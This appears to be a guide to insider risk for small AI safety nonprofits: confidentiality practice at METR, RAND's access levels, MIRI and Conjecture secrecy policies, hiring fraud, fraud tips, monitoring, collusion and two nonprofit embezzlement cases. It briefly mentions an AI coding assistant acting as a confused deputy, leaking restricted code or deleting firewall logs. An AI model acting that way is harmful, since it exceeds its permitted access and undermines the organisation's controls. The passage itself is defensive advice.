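1. METR assigns information about the model to one of six confidentiality levels, which run from public to "internally siloed." Only the researchers directly involved may know what the model can do, when the tests will happen and which developer made it.
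2. METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda." Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab."
3. Staff mark channels and documents with the confidentiality level. Nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for that, and METR controls channel membership centrally.
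4. METR makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code for the evaluation.
5. The researchers run the tests. Only they can prompt the model or read its answers.
6. If someone asks about the work, staff use standard responses. New staff practice these in one-to-one training, in which a colleague asks them sensitive questions in realistic settings.
7. If someone slips, staff can flag it in a dedicated channel. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews what went wrong.

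METR's written policy also lists mistakes that are easy to overlook. A calendar entry shown on the screen outside a meeting room can reveal a project. A researcher who bets on a public prediction market may reveal what they know about a coming model. A truthful denial can also leak information. If staff say "no" whenever METR has no access to a model and "I can't comment" whenever it does, "I can't comment" reveals that METR has access, so they have to give the same answer in both cases.

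METR says the system mainly addresses leaks in conversation and through its infrastructure, though it also reduces insider risk by limiting who knows what. The table lists the two effects separately.

| Measure | Effect on accidents | Effect on a deliberate insider |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality labels | Remind staff how widely they may share something | Almost none, and they show which files are valuable |
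| Block on outside sharing | Stops a document from going to the wrong person | Small, since the insider can photograph the screen |
| Codenames | Hide the developer's name from anyone who overhears | Useful against colleagues outside the project, but not those on it |
| Restricted answers and separate code | Limit what one mistake or stolen account exposes | Strong against colleagues outside the project, but not those on it |
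| Mock questioning | Prepares honest staff for awkward questions | None on an insider, though it helps colleagues resist one who is fishing |
| Log of slips | Shows which mistakes keep happening | Small, unless one person's "slips" form a pattern |

Nothing in the table stops a researcher on the project from telling a friend about it. The system is still useful because it reduces the number of people who could do that from thirty to perhaps five and makes it easier to identify the possible sources of a leak.

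Labels also protect data only where staff apply them, and sensitive data can end up elsewhere, as it did in the database behind METR's public website. A small organization should occasionally check for restricted material in places such as its databases, backups and slides.

### Which of RAND's measures suit a small staff?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort their measures into five levels that match those for model weights. The first two impose little burden, the third begins to constrain daily work, and the top two would change how an organization operates.

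They illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, the team lead writes her a summary of how the results vary with the data, which is all she needs. At the third, a colleague with access to the recipe prepares the summary and sends it through a logged channel. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe and can send her request only through an administrator.

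The second-level answer would work well in an organization of twelve people. It takes the team lead perhaps twenty minutes and gives Dr. Chen what she asked for.

| Measure | RAND's level | Suitable for twelve people? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing sensitive research only with those who need it | 2 | Yes |
| A set procedure for departing staff | 2 | Yes |
| Training staff to recognize attempts to get information | 2 | Yes, with an hour of mock questioning |
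| Protection for people who report security problems | 2 | Yes |
| Codenames and written access lists | 3 | Yes, for unreleased models and hazardous projects |
| Clearing desks and whiteboards | 3 | Yes, in a shared office |
| Software that looks for unusual behavior by staff | 3 | Probably not, since someone has to investigate its alerts |
| Planting false versions of a secret to trace leaks | 4 | No, since a colleague might build on the false version |
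| Reporting personal relationships that could create a risk | 4 | No |
| Living on site | 5 | No |

As with model weights, the second level doesn't cover insiders, so the cheaper third-level measures are worth adding. METR, which has about thirty staff, uses codenames and formal confidentiality levels, so neither requires a large security team.

For departing staff, the RAND report recommends recovering devices, confirming that people have deleted or returned any work material in their personal accounts, and reminding them what they agreed to keep confidential. The reminder should be specific. "Please don't discuss the two codenamed projects or the safeguard results" is more useful than a copy of a contract signed three years earlier, especially for someone who can't remember which results the organization has published.

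An AI assistant can undo many of these restrictions if it becomes a confused deputy, like the update agent that deleted the firewall logs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of an organization's code may reveal restricted code to a staff member who isn't allowed to open it. The organization should either block the assistant from restricted folders or limit it to what the person asking can read.

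### What MIRI and Conjecture tried

Two AI safety organizations have published policies on research that could be dangerous to share. Both organizations were mainly worried that safety research might also help others make AI more powerful.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes two kinds of safety discovery. One would resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the user knows how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety discovery like it would be best shared widely. The other would resemble probability theory, which became one of the foundations of modern AI. A safety discovery like that could speed up the development of dangerous systems. MIRI thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind it would find.

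MIRI therefore made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme response Axios had yet seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work.

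MIRI also had reasons other than danger for restricting its research. It thought that its half-formed ideas were of little use to others and that explaining them took time away from research. Its researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer had to judge whether an idea was safe before mentioning it to a colleague. MIRI expected the policy to speed up its work overall, but also expected substantial drawbacks: hiring and fundraising would be harder, it would get less scientific feedback and give less help to researchers elsewhere, and keeping secrets would take effort.

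Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the undisclosed project that had most excited its director, Nate Soares, had "largely failed." Soares didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed by default. Fundraising seems to have suffered less than MIRI had feared, since the organization received about $6.4 million in 2020. In 2024, after several years of reconsidering its plans, MIRI made policy and communications its top focus.

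Secrecy made the failure less useful to others, whether or not it caused the failure. Ambitious research often fails in public too. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some research areas or why it didn't work. Other researchers could spend years repeating that work.

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, took a narrower approach in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered only information that could speed up the development of very capable AI, and it explicitly excluded information that was merely embarrassing. Conjecture classified each project as secret, private or public. A secret project had a written list of everyone who knew about it. A private one could be shared with a looser group, but Conjecture advised staff to use that category sparingly because its boundaries were unclear.

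The exclusion is worth copying, because a process for reviewing hazards can easily become a way to protect an organization's image. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" for reviewing research before publication. According to the employee, most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was sound, and this affected which projects people were willing to take on.

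Conjecture made secrecy much easier to start than to end. Anyone could ask for a new project to be secret, and the default answer was yes. Relaxing its status from secret to private required every member and the coordinator, who was the chief executive, to agree. Making it public also required a strong majority of trusted outsiders. If five members and the coordinator each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all six would agree only about 53% of the time.

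Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and to check that each project's access list was current. It could do both without reconsidering whether a project still needed to be secret. There appears to be no public account of how often Conjecture used the policy or whether it prevented a leak.

### What secrecy costs

Abram Demski, a researcher who left MIRI, still thinks some worthwhile research should be secret, even highly secret. But he writes in *Leaving MIRI, seeking funding* that highly secretive work left him feeling somewhat burned out. He also thinks secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. MIRI had expected secrecy to speed research up. Both views are judgments by people who were there, and nobody has measured the effect.

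Secrecy can limit the feedback researchers get in a small organization. Suppose three researchers find a prompt that seems to remove the safeguards from every model they test because their script counts some refusals as successes. A fourth colleague might have found the error in an afternoon, but nobody else has seen the script because the project is secret.

The organization can avoid much of this by restricting less. The dangerous part is the prompt, so the team could show colleagues the script and the overall success rates while keeping the prompt to itself. METR similarly restricts information about unreleased models but shares its methods and test tasks more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of that work. If the dangerous part can't be separated, the team should add one reviewer who had no role in producing the result.

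Secrecy also gives power to whoever can see everything. At Conjecture, the chief executive had access to every secret, could veto adding someone to a project, and decided whether a leak was intentional. Conjecture set it up this way because somebody has to settle unclear cases, and because it wanted whoever led the company to know what it was working on. It also applied the policy to senior leaders and named another executive to judge the chief executive if necessary. But that executive would be judging their own boss, and outside review was optional.

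A director could also use secrecy to hide a theft. If staff have learned not to ask about restricted projects, they are less likely to question a false invoice for "consulting on playful-panda" than one for office furniture. The treasurer should therefore see every payee and amount, whatever the project, and be able to ask someone on the project other than the director whether the consultant did the work. The treasurer doesn't need to know the results.

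The most serious drawback of confidentiality rules is that they may keep people quiet about a danger. An evaluator might find that an unreleased model helps with a biological attack, and the director, anxious to keep the developer's goodwill, might leave this out of the report. The evaluator would have signed a confidentiality agreement and would know that an intentional leak means dismissal. Conjecture promised not to fire anyone for raising a concern in good faith, except after particularly egregious sharing. However, its published policy has no explicit exception for taking a concern to a regulator or a lawyer, so an employee would have to guess whether that was allowed.

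### Exceptions and end dates

Organizations should limit secrecy because of these drawbacks, but they still need some. A developer won't share an unreleased model with an organization that talks about it, and some findings could help someone do harm. The policy should specify in advance when staff may break a restriction and when the organization will reconsider it.

The exception for reporting wrongdoing should name whom staff may contact, such as a particular board member, an outside lawyer and the relevant regulators. It should cover serious danger as well as lawbreaking, because much of what worries AI safety researchers may be legal. It should also protect people who report honestly but turn out to be wrong. The person reporting should share only what the recipient needs. For example, a regulator can act on "the model gave working instructions, and the report omits this" without receiving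 the instructions.

An organization can't create this exception alone if a developer's agreement also binds its staff. It should ask the developer to include the same wording in that agreement before anyone signs, and have a lawyer check both documents against local law. If a developer refuses to let evaluators report a serious danger to a regulator, its demands go beyond confidentiality, and the organization should consider turning down the work.

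Naming the permitted recipients reduces the risk that a leaker will use such an exception as an excuse, because telling a regulator in confidence is plainly different from posting a dangerous method online. The exception may also prevent leaks, since people with a credible place to take a concern have less reason to go public. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count whistleblower protection as a security measure because staff need to be able to report security problems, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal.

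Each restriction also needs an end date, because people rarely get around to lifting one that has none. The right date depends on how long the secret will matter. The RAND report notes that some technical advantages last only weeks, while others last for years. For a small organization, these rules would be a reasonable start:

- **Developers' secrets:** ask the developer to confirm what staff may discuss on the day it releases the model, and again when the agreement ends.
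- **Hazardous findings:** review the restriction every six months, with at least one person from outside the project.
- **Personal data:** set a deletion date when collecting it.

If nobody gives a written reason to renew the restriction on a hazardous finding, the finding should become available to all staff. Publishing it should require a separate decision, because the restriction could lapse just because of a missed meeting. A majority of the reviewers should be enough to approve publication, so that one cautious person can't keep a result secret forever.

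Reviewing six restricted projects takes a review group six hours a year, at half an hour per review. Someone should also tell former staff when a restriction ends, since they may otherwise keep avoiding a subject that their old colleagues now discuss openly.

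## Can hiring checks, warning signs and staff reports catch an insider?

Tips from colleagues and outsiders expose more frauds than any other method. Hiring checks miss most future thieves, who usually have no record, though identity checks can stop some applicants who use someone else's name. Warning signs such as money trouble are common among thieves but probably also among honest people, so an organization that acts on them will mostly suspect innocent colleagues. A resignation or an unusual download is a better reason to review someone's recent activity.

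### What a background check can find

In ACFE's 2026 study, 64% of victim organizations had run a background check on the thief before hiring, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. The other 12% found at least one red flag, but the organization hired the person anyway. The most common checks covered employment history (52% of cases) and criminal records (50%). About a third of victims verified education, and about a third contacted references.

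More thorough checks would not have found much more. Only 4% of the thieves had a fraud conviction, and another 6% had faced charges without a conviction. Employers had disciplined or dismissed about 14% for fraud, but often the only employer to do so was the later victim. Previous employers had disciplined only about 6% of all the thieves, so references would have exposed only about that share even if every former employer had disclosed everything it knew.

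Employers also deal with many frauds privately. Victims referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction, so only about 39% of the frauds led to a conviction that the next employer could find. In Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), ACFE's research director, Mason Wilder, says that a thief whose employer stays quiet becomes "some other organization's problem." Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for reporting the Singularity Institute theft.

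These figures probably understate how well checks work, because they cover only people who were hired. If an employer prevented a theft by rejecting an applicant over a conviction, the data can't show it. A criminal record check should have revealed the 2015 guilty pleas of the twin brothers who deleted the government databases.

A small nonprofit should call references for everyone it hires and, where the law allows it, run a criminal record check on anyone who will handle money or administer systems. The caller should find each reference's phone number independently, since a dishonest applicant can supply a friend's. It helps to ask what the applicant actually did, who checked their work, and whether the employer would hire them again.

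Personality screening is less useful. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, recommends in its summary that employers screen applicants for traits such as deceitfulness and aggressiveness. But its detailed discussion calls this impractical because applicants can hide such traits.

### Applicants who use someone else's identity

A background check doesn't help if the applicant is using someone else's clean record. According to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), North Korea is trying to place thousands of state-controlled IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies, and their pay helps fund its weapons programs. In July 2026, South Korea, the United States and nine other countries warned that these workers also steal data and cryptocurrency, as IANS's *South Korea, US, nine other countries issue joint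 alert* (2026) reports. The workers have since moved beyond IT into healthcare and sales jobs, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026), so employers shouldn't limit their checks to engineers.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes a Nashville case in which US companies hired a remote worker they knew as "Andrew M." and mailed laptops to what they believed was his home. Andrew M. was a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen, so a background check would have examined his history rather than that of the person doing the work. The address belonged to Matthew Knoot, who installed remote-access software on the laptops that let a North Korean worker use them from China. At least four companies paid more than $250,000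 for this work in about a year, and then spent over $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems.

Knoot and a New York man, Erick Prince, each received an 18-month sentence in May 2026. Prince had used his company to supply "certified" IT workers who he knew were abroad and using false identities. A nonprofit that hires contractors through an agency should therefore check the contractors' identities itself.

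AI companies are among the victims. In a larger scheme, workers used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department announcement *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Over about ten weeks in early 2024, one of the conspirators accessed the files of a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and stole export-controlled technical data. The announcement does not name the employers, so it is unclear whether any were AI safety organizations.

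The FBI says workers in these schemes almost always take data, because most of them have to record their screens to account for their working day. The recording may happen on a separate device several connections away from the employer's laptop, where the employer's security software can't detect it. A false employee could therefore leak a nonprofit's research in the course of ordinary work.

The people behind these schemes have also adapted to identity checks by paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, and even take drug tests or submit fingerprints. In October 2026, a man with a top secret clearance pleaded guilty in one such scheme (Potomac Local News, *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme*, 2026). The laptops are also harder to find because the workers now spread them over more homes. In September, federal agents raided more than 40 homes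 in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home (Greig, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, 2026).

The FBI says no single indicator reliably identifies these workers, and recommends several layers of checks that continue after hiring. For a remote nonprofit of twelve people, that could mean:

1. Two colleagues interview the applicant on video and ask detailed questions about past work.
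2. Someone checks an identity document during a live call. US employers can also use E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that a person may work there.
3. The new employee collects the laptop in person and spends the first week working beside one of the interviewers.
4. Access to restricted research waits until the employee has worked with the team for a month or two.
5. The administrator watches for remote-control software on the laptop, and the bookkeeper asks about repeated changes of address or bank account.

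The week in person is probably the strongest of these, though the FBI's notice doesn't specifically recommend it. A paid stand-in can show a passport but would struggle to discuss an interpretability experiment for five days. The trip might cost $2,000, much less than the clean-up bills in the Nashville case.

Honest people will sometimes trigger these checks. Plenty of researchers use remote desktop software, and someone who has just moved may change address and bank in the same month. The FBI warns that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and turning away qualified applicants. It also considers filtering by name unreliable, which makes sense because an applicant may be using a stolen American identity. AI safety organizations recruit from many countries, so they should run the same checks on every new hire and treat an odd result as a reason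 to ask questions.

### How frauds come to light

Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 study. Internal audits exposed 15%, reviews by managers 13%, and no other method exposed more than about 5%. An organization of ten people has no internal auditor, so it depends mainly on tips and on whoever reviews the payments.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, while 14% were anonymous. A research nonprofit has few customers, but its suppliers, grant recipients, funders and partner organizations may notice something wrong. Outsiders alerted METR to both the hackers and the database bug in May 2026. A nonprofit should publish its reporting address on its website and in its grant agreements so that outsiders, such as a supplier with an unpaid invoice, can find it.

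Among victim organizations, 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees had a hotline, compared with 85% of larger ones. A small office can close this gap with a web form or an email address. Among people who used a formal channel, 46% used a web form, 34% used email and 23% used the telephone. Those who bypassed formal channels most often told their direct supervisor, who in an office of ten is usually the director.

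In ACFE's data, employees trained to spot fraud were about 20% more likely than untrained ones to submit a tip that exposed one. ACFE says they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had received training and 29% had not. But about 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so most tips would have come from trained people even if training made no difference. Half an hour a year explaining what a false invoice looks like and whom to tell is still worth the time.

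### Who should receive a report among ten people?

Anonymity offers little protection in a small office because the details of a report usually reveal who wrote it. Suppose someone reports anonymously that a researcher claimed the same Berlin flight twice. If only the director, the bookkeeper and the operations lead see expense claims, the report came from one of those three, even if software hid the sender's name. An anonymous report can also be hard to follow up, since the recipient may have no way to ask the sender which flight it was.

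Confidentiality is a more realistic promise. The recipient knows who made the report and tells only those who need to know. The board can back this up by requiring its approval before anyone dismisses, demotes or cuts the pay of a person who has made a report in the past year.

A small organization has three plausible recipients outside its staff.

| Recipient | Main strength | Main weakness | Cost |
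|---|---|---|---|
| A named board member | Knows the organization and can act the same day | May be a friend of the person accused | None |
| An outside lawyer | Knows how to preserve evidence and treat the accused fairly | Represents the organization, so can't advise the person reporting, who may also hesitate to call a lawyer about $300 | Hourly fee |
| An external service shared by several nonprofits | Has no ties to the staff and gains experience from several organizations | Has to pass the report to someone inside before anything happens | A share of the fee |

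A shared reporting service adds little anonymity once it passes on the details of a report. If ten nonprofits with ten staff each use the service, an unsigned report could come from any of a hundred people. But once the service tells one nonprofit about a duplicated Berlin flight, the only people who could have written the report are again the three who see that nonprofit's expense claims. The main benefit of a shared service is independence, which matters most where board members and staff are old friends, as they may well be in a field as small as AI safety.

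In most organizations of this size, it is best for staff to report concerns to a named board member, or to the lawyer if they don't trust that person. Having two recipients also makes it harder for one of them to bury a report. Reports about the director need further safeguards, which the next section covers.

Security Management quotes Wilder's advice to test a reporting channel like any other control. A board member could send a dummy report once a year and see how long the reply takes. The recipient should also know to respond to a real report by first copying the relevant records, before anyone confronts the suspect. A guilty person who learns of the report before then has time to delete them.

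The forum post on AI supply chains proposes that reporting channels should exist mainly to help colleagues who seem to be struggling, so that a report feels less like a betrayal. This is sensible for exhaustion or stress, which can also cause careless mistakes. But an employee who confides in a colleague about debts may be dismayed to learn that the colleague reported the conversation as a security concern. It's safer to keep offers of help separate from the channel for suspected theft, and to ask staff to report actions they have seen, such as a strange payment or a shared password.

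### What a warning sign is worth

Fraud examiners often say that thieves give themselves away by their behavior. In ACFE's 2026 study, 84% of thieves had shown at least one of 20 behavioral signs. The most common were living beyond their means (39%), financial difficulties (29%) and an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer (17%). ACFE also found that 45% had had trouble at work, such as a poor performance review, a refused raise or fear of losing their job.

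ACFE asked only about thieves, so its data don't show how common the same signs were among their honest colleagues. The examiners also answered after they knew who was guilty, which can make ordinary irritability look like a warning sign.

Suppose that 1% of staff are dishonest and that 20% of honest staff show at least one warning sign. Among 1,000 people, about 8 of the 10 dishonest people and 198 of the 990 honest people would show a sign. About 4% of those 206 people would be dishonest, but this result depends heavily on both assumptions.

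| Dishonest staff | Honest staff who show a sign | Share of flagged staff who are dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% | 18% |

Honest people are a large majority in every row. The 20% assumption may be too low because the list of signs is long. If each of the 20 signs appeared in just 2% of honest people, and the signs were unrelated, about a third of honest people would show at least one.

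Under the original assumptions, an office of twenty would have about four honest people showing a sign at any time, and about a one in six chance of having a dishonest person who shows one. Investigating everyone who shows a sign would do a lot of damage for a small chance of finding anything. The absence of a sign is also weak evidence of honesty, since 16% of the thieves showed none.

Some signs are still useful because the right response does no harm to an honest person. ACFE links both unwillingness to share duties and refusal to take vacations to longer frauds. If an operations lead has never let anyone else run payroll, the organization can enforce its two-week vacation rule. An expensive car is much less informative, especially in a field where some people used to work for well-paying technology companies.

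### Resignations, disputes and stolen data

Research on stolen information suggests that the weeks around a resignation are a better time to look. CERT, a program at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases in which insiders took their employers' intellectual property. According to the security company Cyderes's summary of CERT's findings, most of these insiders took at least some of the material in the 30 days before or after they resigned. About 40% were moving to a competitor and a third wanted to start their own business. Very few stole information to sell it.

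This is somewhat relevant to AI safety, where a researcher may leave for an AI developer or a new nonprofit and want to keep working on the same ideas. However, the cases come from other industries, and CERT published much of this research in the early 2010s. Because CERT, like ACFE, started from known thieves, its research can show that thefts tend to happen near a departure, but not that many people who leave steal.

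A resignation is still a much better trigger for a check than a behavioral sign. It has a date, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the person, and it's rare enough to check every time. Suppose three of twenty staff leave in a year. Their 60-day windows total 180 days, or about 2.5% of the year's 7,300 staff-days. If even half of information thefts fall within those windows, checking that 2.5% would cover half of the thefts.

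SecurityWeek reports that Dawn Cappelli, who managed CERT's insider threat center, said most malicious insiders prepare before they leave and act afterward. Prompt removal of access should therefore stop many of them, but not those who have already copied the files or set up another way in. When someone gives notice, a second administrator could spend an hour on these checks:

- large or unusual downloads from restricted folders in the past 30 days
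- files sent to personal email or storage accounts
- new accounts, keys or sharing links that the person has created

To do this, the organization needs to keep its access logs for at least a month or two. It should tell all staff in advance that every departure triggers the same review, and tell departing researchers clearly what they may take. Someone who copies their own published papers and a folder of personal notes has probably done nothing wrong, and a short conversation can settle most doubtful cases.

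Disputes are harder to handle. Researchers quoted in SecurityWeek wrote that people who steal intellectual property tend to first break workplace rules, show resentment or visibly prepare for the theft. They admit that they have no controlled research comparing people who only think about stealing with those who do it. Resentment is common in any workplace, so the calculation above applies to it too.

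Disagreement is an even less reliable warning sign in a research organization. A commenter on the forum post suggests that AI companies face a higher risk because some employees will always oppose their policies, particularly on whether to publish models. The allegations at Stop AI also began with an argument over a message. But an organization that treated dissent as a security risk would teach people to hide it, and might lose the reports it most depends on. After a serious dispute, such as a contested dismissal or a canceled project, the organization should instead check that its normal controls still prevent anyone on either side from moving money, deleting backups or exporting restricted data alone. It should also give the person who lost the argument someone to appeal to, such as a board member.

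### How much should an organization monitor its staff?

The main arguments for monitoring are that it deters misconduct and provides evidence. Theft fell in the restaurants that installed monitoring software, mostly because workers changed their behavior. Logs can also clear an innocent person, which matters in an office of ten where everyone would otherwise be a suspect. A developer that shares an unreleased model may reasonably want proof of who opened the model's files.

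The main argument against close monitoring is that staff cooperation is itself a protection. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) calls insiders' goodwill essential to keeping the risk of deliberate harm low. The forum post similarly warns that extreme monitoring reduces privacy, trust and wellbeing. People who feel watched may be slower to admit that they clicked on a bad link, and researchers who can choose among several employers may prefer one that doesn't record their screens. Neither source measures these effects, so their size is uncertain, but a nonprofit that spends months looking for a good engineer has reason to take them seriously.

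The law also limits monitoring. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer generally needs a lawful basis for monitoring staff, has to tell them what it collects, and may collect only what its purpose requires. A remote team of fifteen can fall under the laws of five countries, so it should get legal advice before it installs anything that records what individuals do.

An organization can avoid much of the conflict by monitoring its sensitive assets and leaving the rest of people's work alone. Logs of payments, changes to administrator settings and downloads from restricted folders relate directly to possible losses and reveal little about anyone's private life. Recording keystrokes, reading private messages or searching employees' social media is much more intrusive, and someone on a small staff would have to find time to review the results.

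The forum post describes a more ambitious system that combines personnel records with computer logs to give each employee a trust score. Someone who logged in at suspicious hours could temporarily lose access to sensitive documents. In a remote team spread across eight time zones, normal working hours for one person are the middle of the night for another, so most of the people locked out would be honest. An alert about an unusually large download is more clearly connected to theft, and a colleague can often resolve it by asking what the download was for.

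The organization should write down what it logs, why, and how long it keeps the logs. Two people should have to agree before anyone examines an individual's records outside the routine checks, and that individual should normally learn of it afterward. Administrators are insiders too, and these rules protect staff from one who is curious or vindictive.

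## Who checks the director, and what happens when people collude?

Only a board that doesn't depend on the director can check the director, and it needs records that the director can't edit. A second approval gives little protection when the second approver works for the first, and none when the two are stealing together. Accountants, auditors, fiscal sponsors, funders and insurers can help, but they often see only what the director shows them, and they can't make a passive board act. San Francisco prosecutors have charged the former chief executives of two nonprofits with felonies, and in both cases outsiders had raised concerns years earlier.

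### Two approvals that amount to one

In the twelve-person nonprofit, the operations lead prepares each payment and the director releases it. A director who wants to pay a sham consultancy can tell the operations lead to prepare the payment and promise to send the invoice later. The operations lead may have doubts, but the director sets their salary and can dismiss them. Accountants use the term "management override" for cases like this, where a person in authority sets aside a control that binds everyone else.

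Suppose 2% of people would knowingly approve a false payment. If two approvers decide independently, the chance that both would do so is 0.04%. If the first approver is the second's boss, and the second therefore goes along with a false payment half the time, the chance is 1%, so the second approval cuts the risk by half instead of by a factor of fifty.

In ACFE's 2026 study, examiners named override of existing controls as the main weakness in 20% of frauds by owners and executives, and poor tone at the top, meaning leaders who set a bad example, in another 20%. More rules would probably have prevented few of the frauds in this 40%. Override was about as common in frauds by employees and managers, but poor tone at the top was the main weakness in only 7% of all frauds.

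Executives also face milder consequences than employees. Victims dismissed 52% of the owners and executives who had committed fraud, compared with 75% of employees. They did not punish 12% of owners and executives, compared with 2% of employees. Some of these people owned the business and had nobody above them. A nonprofit's director answers to a board, but a board that fears losing its founder may be just as reluctant to act.

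The simplest remedy is to limit the director's power over the people who check payments. The director still manages their daily work, but the board can require its approval before anyone dismisses the operations lead or the bookkeeper, or cuts their pay. A board member should also talk privately with each of them twice a year and ask whether anyone has pressed them to make a payment they didn't understand.

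### When two people steal together

Dual approval gives no protection when the two approvers collude, because both want the payment to go through. Nearly half of the frauds in ACFE's study involved more than one person.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The median loss for all cases with two or more people was $224,000, about four times the median for one person acting alone. ACFE thinks this is partly because groups can get around controls. Large schemes may also need more people, and a group is more likely to include somebody senior, so the gap doesn't measure how much dual approval reduces losses. Nonprofits make up about a tenth of both collusive cases and all cases, so collusion is probably no rarer in them than in other organizations.

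The accomplice was another employee in 48% of collusive cases and a supplier in 29%. Collusion with a supplier gets past many of the checks on payments, because the company exists and the invoice is real. Someone also has to check whether the work was worth the price. An inexpensive way to do this for large contracts is to get a second quote from a company chosen by someone other than the person placing the order.

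Dual approval works partly because a thief who asks a colleague to collude risks being reported. That risk is much smaller when the colleague is a close friend, housemate or partner, and people who share a household may both gain from the theft. Even honest friends tend to check each other less carefully. A housemate who notices an odd payment may ask about it over dinner and accept the answer. ACFE doesn't report how many accomplices were friends or partners, so this argument is based on incentives rather than a measured effect.

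People who share a home, a family or a romantic relationship shouldn't be the two approvers for a payment, and neither should review the other's accounts. They can tell the board chair that a close tie exists without describing it. The rule adds almost no work if a third person can approve payments.

### SF SAFE

SF SAFE was a crime-prevention nonprofit that worked with the San Francisco police and had about two dozen staff. Its board fired the executive director, Kyra Worthy, in January 2024, and the organization closed the same day. That July, prosecutors charged her with 34 felonies and accused her of misusing more than $700,000. She has pleaded not guilty, according to SFist's *Fired nonprofit leader under investigation for embezzling 100k sues* (2025). There appears to be no public report of a verdict.

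SF SAFE required more than one signature on any check above $5,000. According to Mission Local's report on her arrest, investigators say Worthy bypassed this rule by forging colleagues' signatures on a check for more than $112,000 and by having a stamp made of the treasurer's signature without his knowledge. If they are right, an approval enforced by the bank would have been much harder to fake than a signature.

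The alleged thefts were poorly hidden. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Former SF SAFE Executive Director Charged with Dozens of Felonies* describes more than $90,000 in payments to a home healthcare worker for Worthy's parents in North Carolina. The invoices contained little more than a statement that the work followed an agreement, and the ledger listed the payments as community meetings and a neighborhood safety project. Three cashier's checks to her landlord, totaling $8,000, also appeared as spending on community events. Anyone who compared the payees with these descriptions could have asked why a healthcare worker and a landlord were being paid for community activities.

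Prosecutors also say that SF SAFE received $512,500 from the city for two partner organizations and spent it on its own expenses. In its last months it stopped withholding and paying payroll taxes for 27 employees, although their pay stayed the same. Much of the alleged damage came from overspending that Worthy tried to conceal, including $350,000 on gift boxes, rather than from money she kept. A treasurer who looks only for theft could miss overspending by a director that is draining the reserves.

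### The United Council for Human Services

In February 2026, prosecutors charged Gwendolyn Westbrook, who had led this homeless charity for nearly two decades, with nine felonies. They accuse her of stealing $91,000 and misappropriating more than $1.2 million in public funds between 2019 and 2023, partly through undocumented cash withdrawals and payments to herself. Associated Press' *Former San Francisco homeless charity CEO stole $1.2 million in public funds* (2026) describes the larger sum as stolen, but prosecutors distinguish the two amounts. Westbrook's arraignment was postponed at her first court date, and there seems to have been no verdict since.

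The San Francisco District Attorney's Office says in *Former Nonprofit CEO Charged with Stealing and Misappropriating Public Funds* (2026) that the charity's former CEO had "near-exclusive financial control" of it. Someone who can withdraw cash, issue payments and approve her own reimbursements doesn't need to forge anything, because there is no control to override.

A former employee, Noel Robinson, sued the charity and Westbrook in February 2023. According to Courthouse News Service's *Former nonprofit CEO asks to delay arraignment on public fund theft charges* (2026), he said he had tried to report misconduct and that the charity then fired him and accused him of the same behavior. His allegations show why a complaint about the director should never pass through the director.

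### What the boards and funders could have seen

| Warning | Who could have acted on it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A school district demanded more than $230,000 from the nonprofit Worthy had run before | SF SAFE's board | 2017, before it hired her |
| Outside accountants urged limits on Worthy's spending | SF SAFE's board | From 2019 |
| Partners complained that SF SAFE hadn't paid them | The police department, which funded SF SAFE | June 2023 |
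| Staff received wages by Venmo or cashier's check, often without pay stubs | SF SAFE's board | Late 2023 |
| The city refused to contract directly with the United Council because of its poor financial records | The United Council's board and its funders | 2009 |
| City auditors found that the group overseeing the United Council's money couldn't see enough of its records | The city | 2017 |
| California suspended the United Council's nonprofit status | Any funder that checked | Summer 2022 |

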